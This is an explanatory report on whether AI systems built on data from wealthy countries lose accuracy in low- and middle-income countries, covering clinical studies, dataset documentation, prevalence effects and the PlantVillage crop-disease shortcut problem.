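# AI built on rich-country data: testing and adapting it for low- and middle-income countries

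## The claim that AI built on rich-country data fails elsewhere

Many AI systems learn from data collected in a few wealthy countries and China. Hospitals, companies and governments then use them in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), those below the World Bank's high-income threshold. *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* (Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues, 2023) tested a skin-diagnosis app on 123 photographs of Ugandan patients. The app's five suggestions included the right diagnosis for 17% of the photographs, whereas the company behind the app, First Derm, had reported 69.9%.

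Skin colour and the mix of diseases probably both contributed to the difference. Only an estimated 5–10% of the app's 63,237 training images showed black skin, while every patient in the Ugandan sample had dark skin. But results within that sample also varied enormously by disease. The app recognised none of the fungal infections, which made up more than a quarter of the photographs, and reportedly 80% of the dermatitis. The 80% figure may be unreliable, because the paper lists 20 images in its dermatitis group, and 16 correct first guesses there would exceed the total of about 11 that it counts across all diseases. Blurred pictures probably don't explain the difference, since both collections came from patients' smartphones and the researchers had removed the unreadable ones. General practitioners, not dermatologists, made the reference diagnoses, so in a few of the cases counted as app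 errors, the doctors may have been wrong instead.

The general claim, that AI built on rich-country data fails elsewhere, has the same trouble as this single case. It bundles together four statements, and any one of them can be true while another is false:

1. People in LMICs are missing, or nearly missing, from the data.
2. The data that do exist come from unusually good conditions, with good equipment, trained staff and complete records.
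3. Accuracy therefore drops when someone uses the system in an LMIC.
4. The people affected had no say in what the developers built.

The weakest part of the claim is the inference that a model will be inaccurate for people missing from its training data. *From theoretical models to practical deployment*, a paper on AI for heart sounds, cites a model for diabetic eye disease that was trained on patients in Singapore and remained effective on patients in Zambia. Tucker and Clement, in *Seeing the Unseen*, suggest why this might happen: the signs of the disease in the retina do not differ inherently between rich and poor people, so a model trained on plenty of those signs can work on both. Yet they also predict that eye-screening devices developed on British, American or Singaporean data will be inaccurate for the large populations left out. The Zambian result is a reason to doubt such an unqualified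 prediction.

Differences in recording conditions can also make AI perform worse within a single country. Most AI for endoscopy (examining the stomach with a camera) was trained on curated images from advanced centres, and according to *Artificial intelligence-driven precision management of Helicobacter pylori*, it performs markedly worse in community medical centres, where image quality and equipment differ.

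Even an accurate system may do a job that nobody local asked for. RAi UK's *Responsible AI to Enable Flourishing in and by Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme, objects that a few organisations, mostly very large technology companies, develop AI for their own objectives. By contrast, Björkegren and Blumenstock (2023), in *Technology for Development*, describe how Togo's government worked with researchers and nonprofit organisations to adapt online ad-targeting technology to find the poorest residents for cash aid during the COVID-19 pandemic. The teams interviewed tens of thousands of beneficiaries to fit the system to local ideas of poverty.

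### How to measure a loss of accuracy

Developers train a model on one set of examples, the training set, and then score it on examples they have held back, the test set. If both sets come from the same hospitals or websites, a high score is good evidence of how well the model will perform there, but rather weak evidence of how well it will perform elsewhere. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The patients, their diseases, the cameras or the way clerks enter blood results may differ.

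Most of the other terms can be read off one small table. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System flags the person | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| System does not flag | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 90 of 270, or 33%. PPV depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 20 people in the thousand had it instead of 100, the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 18 people correctly and 196 wrongly, and PPV would fall to about 8%.

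Most systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that score triggers an action such as a referral. With a higher threshold, the system sends fewer healthy people to hospital but misses more sick ones. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures the quality of the scores independently of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A system with a good AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold a clinic uses.

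*Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports on models trained on Oxford patients to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.82 across four groups of British hospitals, but the neural network's AUC was 0.58 at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 at one in Hanoi. The researchers had set the threshold to give 85% sensitivity. In Ho Chi Minh City, sensitivity was 91% but specificity was only 14%, because the model flagged nearly everybody. About 75% of the patients in that dataset had COVID-19, and the PPV works out at about 76%, so a flag gave a doctor almost no information.

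British data is probably less to blame for this than it first appears. Both Vietnamese hospitals specialise in infectious disease and were taking severe cases, so the model had to tell COVID-19 from illnesses like bacterial pneumonia, whereas a patient without COVID-19 in a British emergency department might have a broken leg. When Yang and colleagues trained a model from scratch on patients from Ho Chi Minh City alone, it reached 0.66 there, a real gain over 0.58. More than half of the gap to the British figures remained, either because the task was harder or because there were too few local records.

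### From image collections to clinics

Researchers began measuring where training data came from with *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017). The Google team examined Open Images and ImageNet, two public image collections that developers everywhere used to train image classifiers. They could identify the country for about 2 million of the some 9 million pictures in Open Images. More than 32% of those came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe accounted for 60%, while 1% came from China and 2% from India. In ImageNet, around 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

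They then tested whether the imbalance mattered. People in Hyderabad, India, searched the web for pictures that matched given labels and came from a community they identified with, and the team ran these pictures through classifiers trained on each collection. In the well-known example, the ImageNet classifier tended to label Indian bridegrooms as chain mail, the armour. In every case the researchers checked, the classifier had relied on the bridegroom's face rather than his embroidered clothing. In a separate set of web photographs, a classifier trained on Open Images identified American bridegrooms with consistently high confidence, but its confidence varied widely for Ethiopian and Pakistani ones.

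Shankar and colleagues acknowledged that they could trace only part of each collection to a location, perhaps not a random part, and that they concentrated on labels for people. They also noted that the test pictures came through web searches and filters that depend on image classifiers. If anything, this should make the gap look smaller than it is, because pictures that existing software could not recognise at all would never have turned up.

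Two years later, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, used Dollar Street rather than images from the web. Dollar Street contains photographs that a team of photographers took in 264 homes in 54 countries, with each household's income recorded. Five commercial recognition services and one model trained on public data all did worse on poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households living on under $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and about 15 points lower in Somalia or Burkina Faso than in the United States. The commercial services suggested food for a photograph of soap in Nepal.

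But some of that gap comes from the labels. DeVries and colleagues noticed that a Dollar Street picture from a poor home might be labeled "refrigerators" but show pots used to keep things cool. It seems unfair to mark a classifier wrong for not identifying a refrigerator in such a picture. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) followed this up by replacing the names of objects with descriptions of what people use them for, and the difference between richer and poorer households shrank.

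From 2020 onward, researchers also studied finished systems in working clinics, including an eye-screening tool in Thailand. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of medical AI that was approved for clinical use or already in it. In the places and populations where the systems were developed, the AI was right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. Elsewhere the AI fell to 74.1%, against 76.3% for clinicians, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is about the best summary available of how systems perform outside the settings they were built in, but "elsewhere" includes other cities in the same country, and none of the 171 studies came from a low-income country.

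### Four rival views

Plenty of people who accept these findings doubt that rich-country data are the main problem, or that more local data are the remedy.

Some expect larger general models to close the gap without any special effort, and for written language they have a strong case. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores on a broad knowledge exam as a percentage of each model's own score in English, and Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. An earlier version of the table, with older models and a somewhat different set of translated questions, showed Yoruba scores ranging from 46.1% to 78.9%. The cheapest current model in the table, Claude Haiku 5.5, still reaches only 87.0% in Yoruba, which matters to anyone on a small budget.

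The record for photographs is much less encouraging. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, compared 98 vision models and found that the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Accuracy rose on African photographs, but it rose almost twice as fast on European ones. On GeoDE, a second worldwide collection, the regions improved at similar rates, so better models don't always widen the gap. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports a slightly smaller income gap for a newer family of models than for its predecessor. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how well models will transfer, again found that better models gained more on photographs of richer homes.

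A second group thinks that data get too much attention and that most failures come from poor infrastructure and workflow, such as power cuts, missing internet connections and referrals that don't lead to care. Mateen, chief AI officer at the global health organisation PATH, argues in *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails* that African health AI depends as much on "boring infrastructure" as on bold capital. Better training data cannot help a clinic that has no power to run the system, so figures on access give this view some support. Okolo (2024) reports in *Examining AI in Low and Middle-Income Countries* that 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access and 49.3% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have electricity.

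Another argument is that an imperfect tool may be better than no specialist. Uganda has roughly one doctor for every 25,000 people, according to Kamulegeya and colleagues, and far fewer dermatologists, so for many patients the alternative to a mediocre app is no opinion at all. Chen and colleagues lean this way too, describing a "performance parity paradox" in which, for underrepresented groups, AI loses its lead over clinicians but perhaps does no worse than they do. In lower-middle-income countries, the AI scored 76.7% and the clinicians 82.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included very few studies, so it does not show that the two are equal.

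The last objection is to the remedy of collecting more data from people who are missing from it. This can become extraction, where outsiders take the data and labour and the benefits go elsewhere. Okolo warns that Western companies increasingly send data labelling to LMICs and look there for new sources of data, and points to investigations of harmful conditions among annotators and content moderators in Kenya, Venezuela and the Philippines. Data can also be used against the people it describes. Tucker and Clement, who generally favour fuller data, note that a government could use digital profiles to cut people off from banking, trains or the internet.

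### What "LMIC" covers

"Elsewhere" covers a wide range of countries. By the 2024 thresholds that Okolo lists, the World Bank's low- and middle-income groups include countries with national incomes from under $1,145 to $14,005 per person. The meaning of "LMIC" also varies. Okolo applies it only to the low and lower-middle groups, which leaves out China. This is a large omission because China supplied more of the patient groups in the review by Chen and colleagues than the United States did.

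Countries also change income groups for reasons that have no bearing on whether an AI system will work there. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Viet Nam moved up to upper-middle income in the July 2026 update after years of fast growth. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its calculated income per head.

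A result from one LMIC may not carry over to another. *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children* describes models trained to predict severe dengue in Vietnamese patients. On Thai patients, their AUCs were on average 11% lower for dengue shock, the most dangerous complication, and 17% lower for a broader measure of severe illness. Neither country is rich, but the two sets of patients were different. A reassuring result from a prosperous place may also not hold in poorer ones. *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries* finds that the loss of accuracy in LMICs is consistent but often modest. In one example it gives, the AUC of a model for predicting response to a cancer drug fell from 0.9956 to 0.9795, but the LMIC patients came from Guangdong, one of China's richer provinces.

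Differences within a country can be just as wide. RAi UK points out that Indonesia has more than 600 ethnic groups and over 700 languages. Tucker and Clement call groups that leave few digital traces "data deserts". Their examples include informal workers, displaced people and many women, and they mention rural communities in Laos where fewer than 1% of people have taken up broadband. For southern Africa, Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026) warns that data that appear to measure health need may instead reflect who can reach a clinic and which facilities have working digital systems. Even a model trained entirely on one of these countries' own hospital records could therefore be based on data from very few of its rural patients.

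## Finding out whose data a system was built and tested on

Before trying an AI system on patients, a ministry or hospital can learn a lot about it by asking the developer where its data came from. The questions need to cover both the data used to train the model and the data used to measure its advertised accuracy.

Suppose Malawi's health ministry is considering software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and the developer advertises a sensitivity of 93%. The product and the developer's answers are invented.

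| Question | Developer's answer | Concern for rural clinics in Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries do the patients come from? | United States and India | No African patients |
| What kind of facility? | Teaching hospitals and a private hospital chain | Clinics may see milder or earlier cases |
| Which devices? | Fixed digital X-ray machines | Clinics would use portable ones |
| Who recorded the images? | Specialist radiographers | Clinic staff have less training |
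| Who labelled them, and how? | One radiologist looked at each image | No laboratory test confirmed the disease |
| What are the dates? | 2011–2017 | Machines and patients may have changed |
| Whom did you exclude? | Children, people with HIV, anyone with a blurred image | HIV is common in Malawi and can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray |
| Did training and test data come from the same source? | Yes, a random fifth of the images became the test set | No evidence from any other hospital |

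Most people would look at the countries first. In this example the labels and the test set deserve at least as much attention.

The labels came from a radiologist, so the 93% is how often the software agreed when the radiologist saw tuberculosis in a picture. Nobody knows how often it finds the disease itself. This problem is widespread in dentistry. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* covers 44 studies of AI that searches dental images for infection at the tip of a tooth's root. Roughly four in five compared the AI with somebody's reading of the same image, or didn't state what they compared it with. Only six used an independent standard suited to the task.

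A test set split off from the training data is weak evidence about other hospitals, and testing on a second dataset doesn't always solve this. Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025), in *State of Abdominal CT Datasets*, reviewed 46 public collections of abdominal scans and found that only 20,559 of the 50,256 scans were distinct. One collection, CT-ORG, takes about 94% of its 140 scans from another, LiTS. A developer could train a model on LiTS, test it on CT-ORG and truthfully report two different datasets, even though almost all the test images were also training images. A buyer should therefore ask for the name of each dataset and the hospitals that supplied it.

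It also helps to ask whether the test involved any patients, since nearly half of clinical AI studies still rely on simulated scenarios, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field.

A dataset's age matters because popular datasets stay in use for decades. *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* finds that most studies use a few North American and European collections of breast X-rays. Two that remain popular, DDSM and MIAS, date from the 1990s. Researchers use newer collections, including VinDr-Mammo from Vietnam, less often.

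### What documentation to expect

Some developers won't know the answers, and public documents often don't include them. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* looks at regulatory dossiers for AI devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's list. Only 3.6% disclose patients' race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% report anything about patients' social or economic position, and 46.1% provide detailed performance data. Research papers have similar gaps. Chen and colleagues found 510 studies that fitted their review of medical AI but dropped 339 because the information on patients or performance was incomplete.

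STANDING Together, an international project, is the most detailed attempt to improve this for health data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 29 recommendations. Eighteen are for the people who put datasets together. They should explain in plain language where the data came from, how they selected the records, which groups are missing and why, which devices took the measurements and who assigned the labels.

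Two of the paper's examples show why devices and labels are on that list. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, give readings that are too high for people with darker skin, and a model trained on those readings can pick up the error. An American algorithm for allocating care used past healthcare spending to measure how much care people needed. Black patients had historically received too few resources, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Adding more Black patients' records would not have fixed that, because spending would have understated their needs too.

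The other eleven recommendations are for people who use datasets to build or test AI. They should name in advance the groups the system might serve badly, report its accuracy for each group, and explain any mismatch between the dataset's original purpose and the product's. A company can share a description of its data even if it cannot share the data itself.

The paper's most useful idea for a buyer is probably that missing documentation is itself a limitation. If a developer writes "we don't know who labelled these images", the ministry can act on that information.

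The recommendations are voluntary unless a funder or regulator requires them. Alderman and colleagues intend them to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist, which seems right, since a developer can complete a checklist for an unsuitable dataset. The recommendations are based on expert agreement, reached through several rounds of voting and a final meeting in Birmingham, England, rather than on evidence that better documentation improves care. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, although some only reviewed a draft online. The people at the final meeting and in the working group came from nine countries.

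Guidance of this kind is also recent. *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, a review from the same project, found only one relevant paper from 2015, but the number grew rapidly from 2018 onward. Later datasets can still be poorly described. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a review that found major documentation gaps in more than 75% of the COVID-19 datasets that AI developers reused most often.

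### Where the data, trials and money are

A developer who does answer will probably name a rich country or China. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) identified 7,314 papers on clinical AI from 2019 and reported that 40.8% of the databases came from the United States, 13.7% from China, 6.7% from the United Kingdom and 5.7% from Germany.

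Those percentages come from far fewer than 7,314 papers. Reviewers read two random samples of 300 papers each, and 505 of the 600 named a usable source. The American share was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other. Random samples of that size would very rarely differ by 16 points, so the reviewers may have labelled the papers differently. One sample also lists four databases from North Korea, which is probably a mistake. Celi and colleagues considered the samples comparable and pooled them to get an American share of 40.8%, but "between a third and a half" is a safer estimate. The disagreement between the samples doesn't affect the finding about Africa. Among the 505 databases, one came from Zambia and one from South Africa.

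Competitions, where teams build models on a shared dataset, have a similar imbalance. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found that North America's share of the competition data was 15.9 times its share of the world's population. Europe's share of the data was 7.9 times its population share, and Africa's was a tenth.

Clinical trials show where people have tested AI, which can differ from where they built it. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) identifies 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. Western Europe had 33% of them, North America 27% and East Asia 21%, which adds up to 81%, not the 86% given in the paper's summary. Africa had 2.2%, and South Asia, home to about a quarter of the world's people, had 1.0%. Not all of these studies are trials in the usual sense, since 38% only check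 a model against existing records.

The ranking of countries depends on the registry. Kwon (2025), in *Beyond the Growth*, searched the World Health Organization's platform, which combines more than 20 registries, and kept the 596 trials in which AI was a core part of the intervention or diagnosis. China accounted for 35.6% of the country entries and the United States for 8.5%. Only 8.7% of the trials with a known location took place in more than one country, so a trial seldom shows how well a system works across countries.

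Low-income countries are almost absent from every count that separates them out:

- *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found three among 3,106 studies.
- Yang, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Disparities in clinical studies of AI enabled applications from a global perspective*, found one among 159, in Mozambique.
- In the review by Chen and colleagues, which found none, 62.2% of the patient groups came from high-income countries, 32.9% from upper-middle-income countries and 4.9% from lower-middle-income ones.

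These are counts of research, and hospitals may well be using systems that nobody has registered or published anything about.

Investment is concentrated too. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) estimates that the training-data industry had raised $32 billion in venture capital by 2023. American companies received 56%, Chinese companies 17%, EU companies 15%, Indian companies 3%, British companies 2% and companies elsewhere 6%. The World Bank identified start-ups by phrases like "data management" in their descriptions, so many of them may have little to do with AI training.

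The money also doesn't show who appears in the data. Companies often send labelling work to LMICs, so a developer who mentions a Kenyan data partner may mean that Kenyan workers labelled photographs of American streets. It is worth asking separately who did the labelling and who is in the pictures.

Poorer countries sometimes have more data than richer ones. *Paper2Data* (2026) catalogued 65,632 datasets about cities and found the fewest for upper-middle-income countries. It attributes this to international programmes such as the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover many poorer countries, and to the mature statistical systems of rich countries. For language datasets, however, *AtlasNLP* (2026) finds far more in high-income countries. In the dental review, Turkey, China, Saudi Arabia and India supplied the most lead authors, although none came from sub-Saharan Africa. A buyer should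 therefore look for counts in the relevant field and not assume that the general pattern holds.

### What a country's name leaves out

Grouping countries together can make the data look more varied than they are. *Contribution of artificial intelligence research to the development of inclusive applications* counted 25 studies from LMICs among 93 on AI for people with disabilities, but 13 of the 25 came from China.

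Raw totals also ignore population. In *Artificial intelligence for women's reproductive health*, 51.7% of 116 studies came from LMICs, where the great majority of the world's women live. The paper calculates that high-income countries had 23 times as many studies per million women. That looks too high. The two groups produced nearly equal numbers of studies, so the gap should be close to the ratio of their populations, roughly six to one, which is still large.

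Even data labelled with a single country may come from only a small part of it. "Data from India" may mean one hospital in Mumbai. Chen and colleagues found that the Chinese and American patients in their review came mostly from affluent regions or cities. In the ClinicalTrials.gov analysis, 77.2% of the studies that gave the number of sites had only one.

Suppose a developer has trained a model on records from a private hospital in Nairobi and offers it to a rural clinic in northern Kenya. The hospital's patients could pay or had insurance, and they lived close enough to come. Many had earlier scans and blood tests on file. People who reach the rural clinic may have waited longer, have other illnesses and have no earlier records at all. If the model relies on a previous test result, it will lack that input for patients without one. Alderman and colleagues give a related warning that, in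 records from a single health system, people who can't afford to travel to appointments may have more gaps in their data than other patients.

The same thing happens in rich countries. Celi and colleagues describe eye-disease models built on data from about 530 trial participants in the Americas. More than 80% of the participants were white and fewer than 1% were Native American or Alaskan, even though diabetes, which causes the disease, is more than twice as common among Native Americans. It is therefore more useful to ask about the facility and the patients who reach it than about the country, which is only a rough guide to both.

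### How much a gap in the data proves

The tuberculosis software could still work in Malawi, just as the eye-disease model from Singapore worked in Zambia. Celi and colleagues, who documented the imbalance, still think that models built on American and Chinese data can be valuable elsewhere. They suggest that developers train a model where data are plentiful and then adjust it with a smaller amount of local data.

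The evidence from systems in use is reason for caution, but it is not conclusive. In the review by Chen and colleagues, the AI was right 83.2% of the time for patients in China and the United States and 79.5% for patients elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians outside those two countries scored 77.6%. But Chen and colleagues caution that clinicians in poorly resourced places may be overworked and have bad equipment, so an AI that matches them may still not be good enough. They add that researchers in LMICs may publish successes more readily than failures, which would make the AI look better there than it is.

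Alderman and colleagues distinguish between datasets that include too few people from a group and datasets where the people included aren't typical of the group. Ten thousand X-rays from the main hospital in Lilongwe, Malawi's capital, would help only with the first problem, because the hospital's patients aren't typical of Malawians as a whole.

The ministry can use the answers to work out which gaps could plausibly change the images the model receives. HIV and a portable machine could both alter a chest X-ray, but nationality alone is unlikely to. The ministry should therefore ask the developer for results from people with HIV and from portable machines. If there are none, a local test needs to include enough of both.

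## How controlled data differ from working conditions, and what that does to a model

The tuberculosis software in Malawi could make errors because an X-ray was taken on a portable machine or because the patient has HIV, but these errors would arise for different reasons and need different remedies. Statisticians describe such differences in terms of x, the input a model receives, such as an X-ray, and y, what it has to predict, such as whether the patient has tuberculosis.

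- p(x) is how often each kind of input turns up. Portable machines might make grainy X-rays more common.
- p(y) is how common each answer is. A clinic that screens everybody will see a smaller share of tuberculosis than a chest ward.
- p(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is how often an answer is right for inputs that look a certain way. A shadow on the lung might usually mean tuberculosis in one hospital and an old scar in another.

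A model learns an estimate of p(y|x) from its training data, then applies that estimate everywhere, whether or not it still holds.

The three quantities depend on each other through Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x|y) describes how the disease looks in people who have it. If the disease becomes rarer but looks the same, p(y|x) falls, and a count of local cases may be enough to correct for that. If the disease looks different, the model needs new examples.

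### Cameras, light and backgrounds

New equipment changes p(x), the distribution of inputs. Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, examined 19,408 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme for diabetic eye disease and found that 20.9% were ungradable, meaning too poor to read. The share was 43% for a 2-megapixel camera, 6% for a 12-megapixel one and 22% for an 18-megapixel one, so more pixels didn't guarantee better pictures. Each camera photographed different patients, which may account for part of the variation.

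On the readable photographs, the AI performed well across the different cameras. It found more of the diseased eyes than the local graders did in all eight camera groups, but it also raised more false alarms in five of them.

A clinic can detect a change in p(x), the distribution of the model's inputs, without knowing any patient's diagnosis. In the first week, it can compare the share of its images that are ungradable, the brightness of its images and the spread of the model's scores with the developer's figures.

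### How common the condition is

A change in p(y) affects how much a flag tells the doctor. The formula for positive predictive value (PPV) is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. The fraction divides the number of sick people the model flags by the total number of people it flags. Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity moves from a hospital department to a village screening programme, and each site tests 1,000 people.

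| | Hospital, 20% prevalence | Village, 1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| Sick people flagged | 180 | 9 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 990 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 99 |
| PPV | 180 / 260 = 69% | 9 / 108 = 8% |

The model would give the same X-ray the same score in both places, and it still flags nine in ten sick people and one in ten healthy ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of disease by nine (90% divided by 10%) wherever the model is used. In the hospital, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4. In the village, they rise from 1:99 to 9:99, so 11 of every 12 flagged people are healthy.

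Staff in the village programme would notice that the model flagged 11% of people instead of 26%, and that follow-up tests confirmed the disease in few of them. In practice, sensitivity might also fall because screening reaches people at an earlier stage of disease, but PPV would drop sharply even if sensitivity stayed the same.

### What a sign means

An input can resemble a model's training data but mean something different in a new setting. PLACE's *AI Has a Geography Problem* reports that models trained largely on North American aerial images sometimes classified Caribbean homes as parking lots, because the homes have flat concrete roofs that withstand hurricanes. PLACE gives no figures, and it has an interest in the argument because it collects such images for governments. The error is still plausible, since a model could learn from North American images that flat grey rectangles are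 usually parking lots.

The Oxford COVID-19 model probably had the same trouble in Vietnam's infectious-disease hospitals.

Unlabelled local images won't reveal this problem, because they may look like the training images. Someone has to find the true answers for a sample of local cases and check whether those with a given score turn out positive as often as they did before. If the rate has changed and a change in prevalence doesn't explain it, the signs probably mean something different. Moving the threshold is then a poor remedy, since the model may be ranking cases in the wrong order.

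### Missing records and unusual samples

Leaving out ungradable photographs also changes who appears in the results. In the Thai data, people with ungradable photographs were 66 years old on average, against 58 for the others, and had worse eyesight. A study that excludes these people measures accuracy on a younger group with better sight. A hospital can check for this by comparing people who have complete records with people who don't.

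How examples are chosen can distort the data even when every record is complete. Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2019), in *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis*, trained a phone app on 2,415 photographs of cassava leaves from Tanzania. Experts had picked the photographs that showed the most severe symptoms. The team wanted to know whether a model trained on the clearest cases could recognise milder ones, which would help farmers act earlier.

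The researchers tested the app on 120 leaves in a Tanzanian field, half with mild symptoms and half with pronounced ones. Sensitivity had been 68% on held-out photographs from the original collection, but in field photographs it was 39% for pronounced symptoms and 17% for mild ones. Positive predictive value, the share of the app's positive diagnoses that were correct, fell much less, from 94% on the held-out photographs to 92% for pronounced symptoms and 75% for mild ones. Missing mild cases while usually being right about flagged ones suggests that a model's training examples were too clear-cut.

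Symptom severity can't explain why performance dropped for pronounced symptoms. The training photographs were taken with a digital camera and the field photographs with a phone, so the inputs differed too. The app also showed only detections with at least 85% confidence, and a lower threshold would have caught more disease. Farmers might get worse results than the researchers, who shaded the leaves with an umbrella on sunny days and wiped them clean. All the photographs came from Tanzania, so using local data did not prevent the problem.

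### A convenient substitute for the outcome

The outcome recorded in a dataset may be only a substitute for the one people want to know about. Developers use data that already exist, such as healthcare spending in place of illness, or a family's later contact with the authorities in place of harm to a child. The substitute can become less accurate when a system is used in a new setting, since spending is a particularly poor guide to illness where many people can't afford care.

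An expert's opinion of a cassava leaf is a convenient substitute for knowing whether the plant carries a virus, which is what matters. Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, had two experts judge 75 plants by eye and compared their answers with laboratory tests for the viruses. Developers of other systems could check their labels the same way on a small sample. A model that agrees with its labels but not with a better measurement has learned to predict the label rather than the condition it stands for.

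### PlantVillage: from 99% to 31%

PlantVillage is a public collection of leaf photographs, made to help farmers diagnose crop disease by phone. According to *A Survey of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, its creators picked leaves, laid them on black or grey sheets and photographed them in sun, cloud and shade.

In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) used 54,306 of these photographs, covering 14 crops and 26 diseases. A model had to choose among 38 answers, such as potato with late blight or healthy peach, so random guessing would be right 2.6% of the time. They tried 60 combinations of network design, training method, picture type and split between training and test sets.

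The best model correctly classified 99.35% of the held-out photographs, and several checks made this result seem reliable. When the researchers knew that several pictures showed the same leaf, they kept them all in either the training set or the test set. A model trained on only a fifth of the collection correctly classified 98.2% of the rest. Removing the backgrounds lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

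They then collected two small sets of pictures from Bing's image search and an online image library. Accuracy was 31.4% on 121 pictures and 31.7% on 119. With so few pictures, the true figure could plausibly be between about 23% and 40%. The results may also be slightly too high, because the paper reports the best model's result for each set, and a different model was best each time. When the researchers told the model which crop it was looking at, as a farmer could, accuracy rose to 48% and 55%, compared with 23% and 31% for guessing. These results show that accuracy can fall when a model is used outside controlled conditions, even without a change of country, but they don't measure performance on farms in LMICs because the pictures came from websites.

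*Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) gives a reason to doubt Mohanty and colleagues' expectation that more pictures, and more varied ones, would be enough to raise accuracy substantially. Noyan reduced each photograph to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. These pixels contained no information about disease, only about the background and the light. A simple model trained on them chose the right answer 49% of the time. The same test on a collection of handwritten digits gave 11.7%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing.

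The likely explanation is that people photograph leaves in batches. Suppose someone photographs a pile of tomato leaves with the same virus in one afternoon, on one sheet, in the same light. A model can then predict the disease from the shade of grey in a corner of the image, because that shade identifies the batch. This shortcut also raises the test score, since held-out photographs from that afternoon share the shade, but it is useless in a farmer's field.

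Light and focus affect the leaf as well as the background, so removing the background doesn't remove the problem. Noyan trained another model on a single number for each picture, its blurriness. The model was right 11.7% of the time with whole pictures and 10.0% with the leaf alone, both well above the 2.6% expected from guessing. This may be why Mohanty and colleagues lost so little accuracy when they removed the backgrounds.

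Adding photographs to a dataset can give a model a shortcut. In one extended version of PlantVillage with 58 possible answers, 28 had only laboratory photographs and 18 had only field ones. A model could rule out those 18 just by recognising that a picture was taken in a laboratory.

The eight-pixel result shows that a shortcut was available, but not that larger networks rely on it. *TinyCNN* (Ho-Lam and Nguyen, 2026) mapped which parts of a picture most influenced models trained on PlantVillage and found that they were mostly background, even when the answer was right. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) used a simpler check that other developers could copy, testing a model on the original photographs, on the leaves alone and on the backgrounds alone. Although the model had been trained with altered backgrounds to discourage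 the shortcut, it still got 24% of the background-only pictures right, against 6.7% for guessing, and 97% of the leaf-only ones. Some of that 24% may come from leaf outlines that were still visible after the leaves were masked.

### What later crop models achieved in the field

Ten years after the original result, models trained only on PlantVillage still do much worse on photographs with natural backgrounds and light. Ho-Lam and Nguyen trained a network designed for phones on PlantVillage. It was right 99.77% of the time on PlantVillage images, but only 28.57% of the time on PlantDoc, a collection of photographs with natural backgrounds and light.

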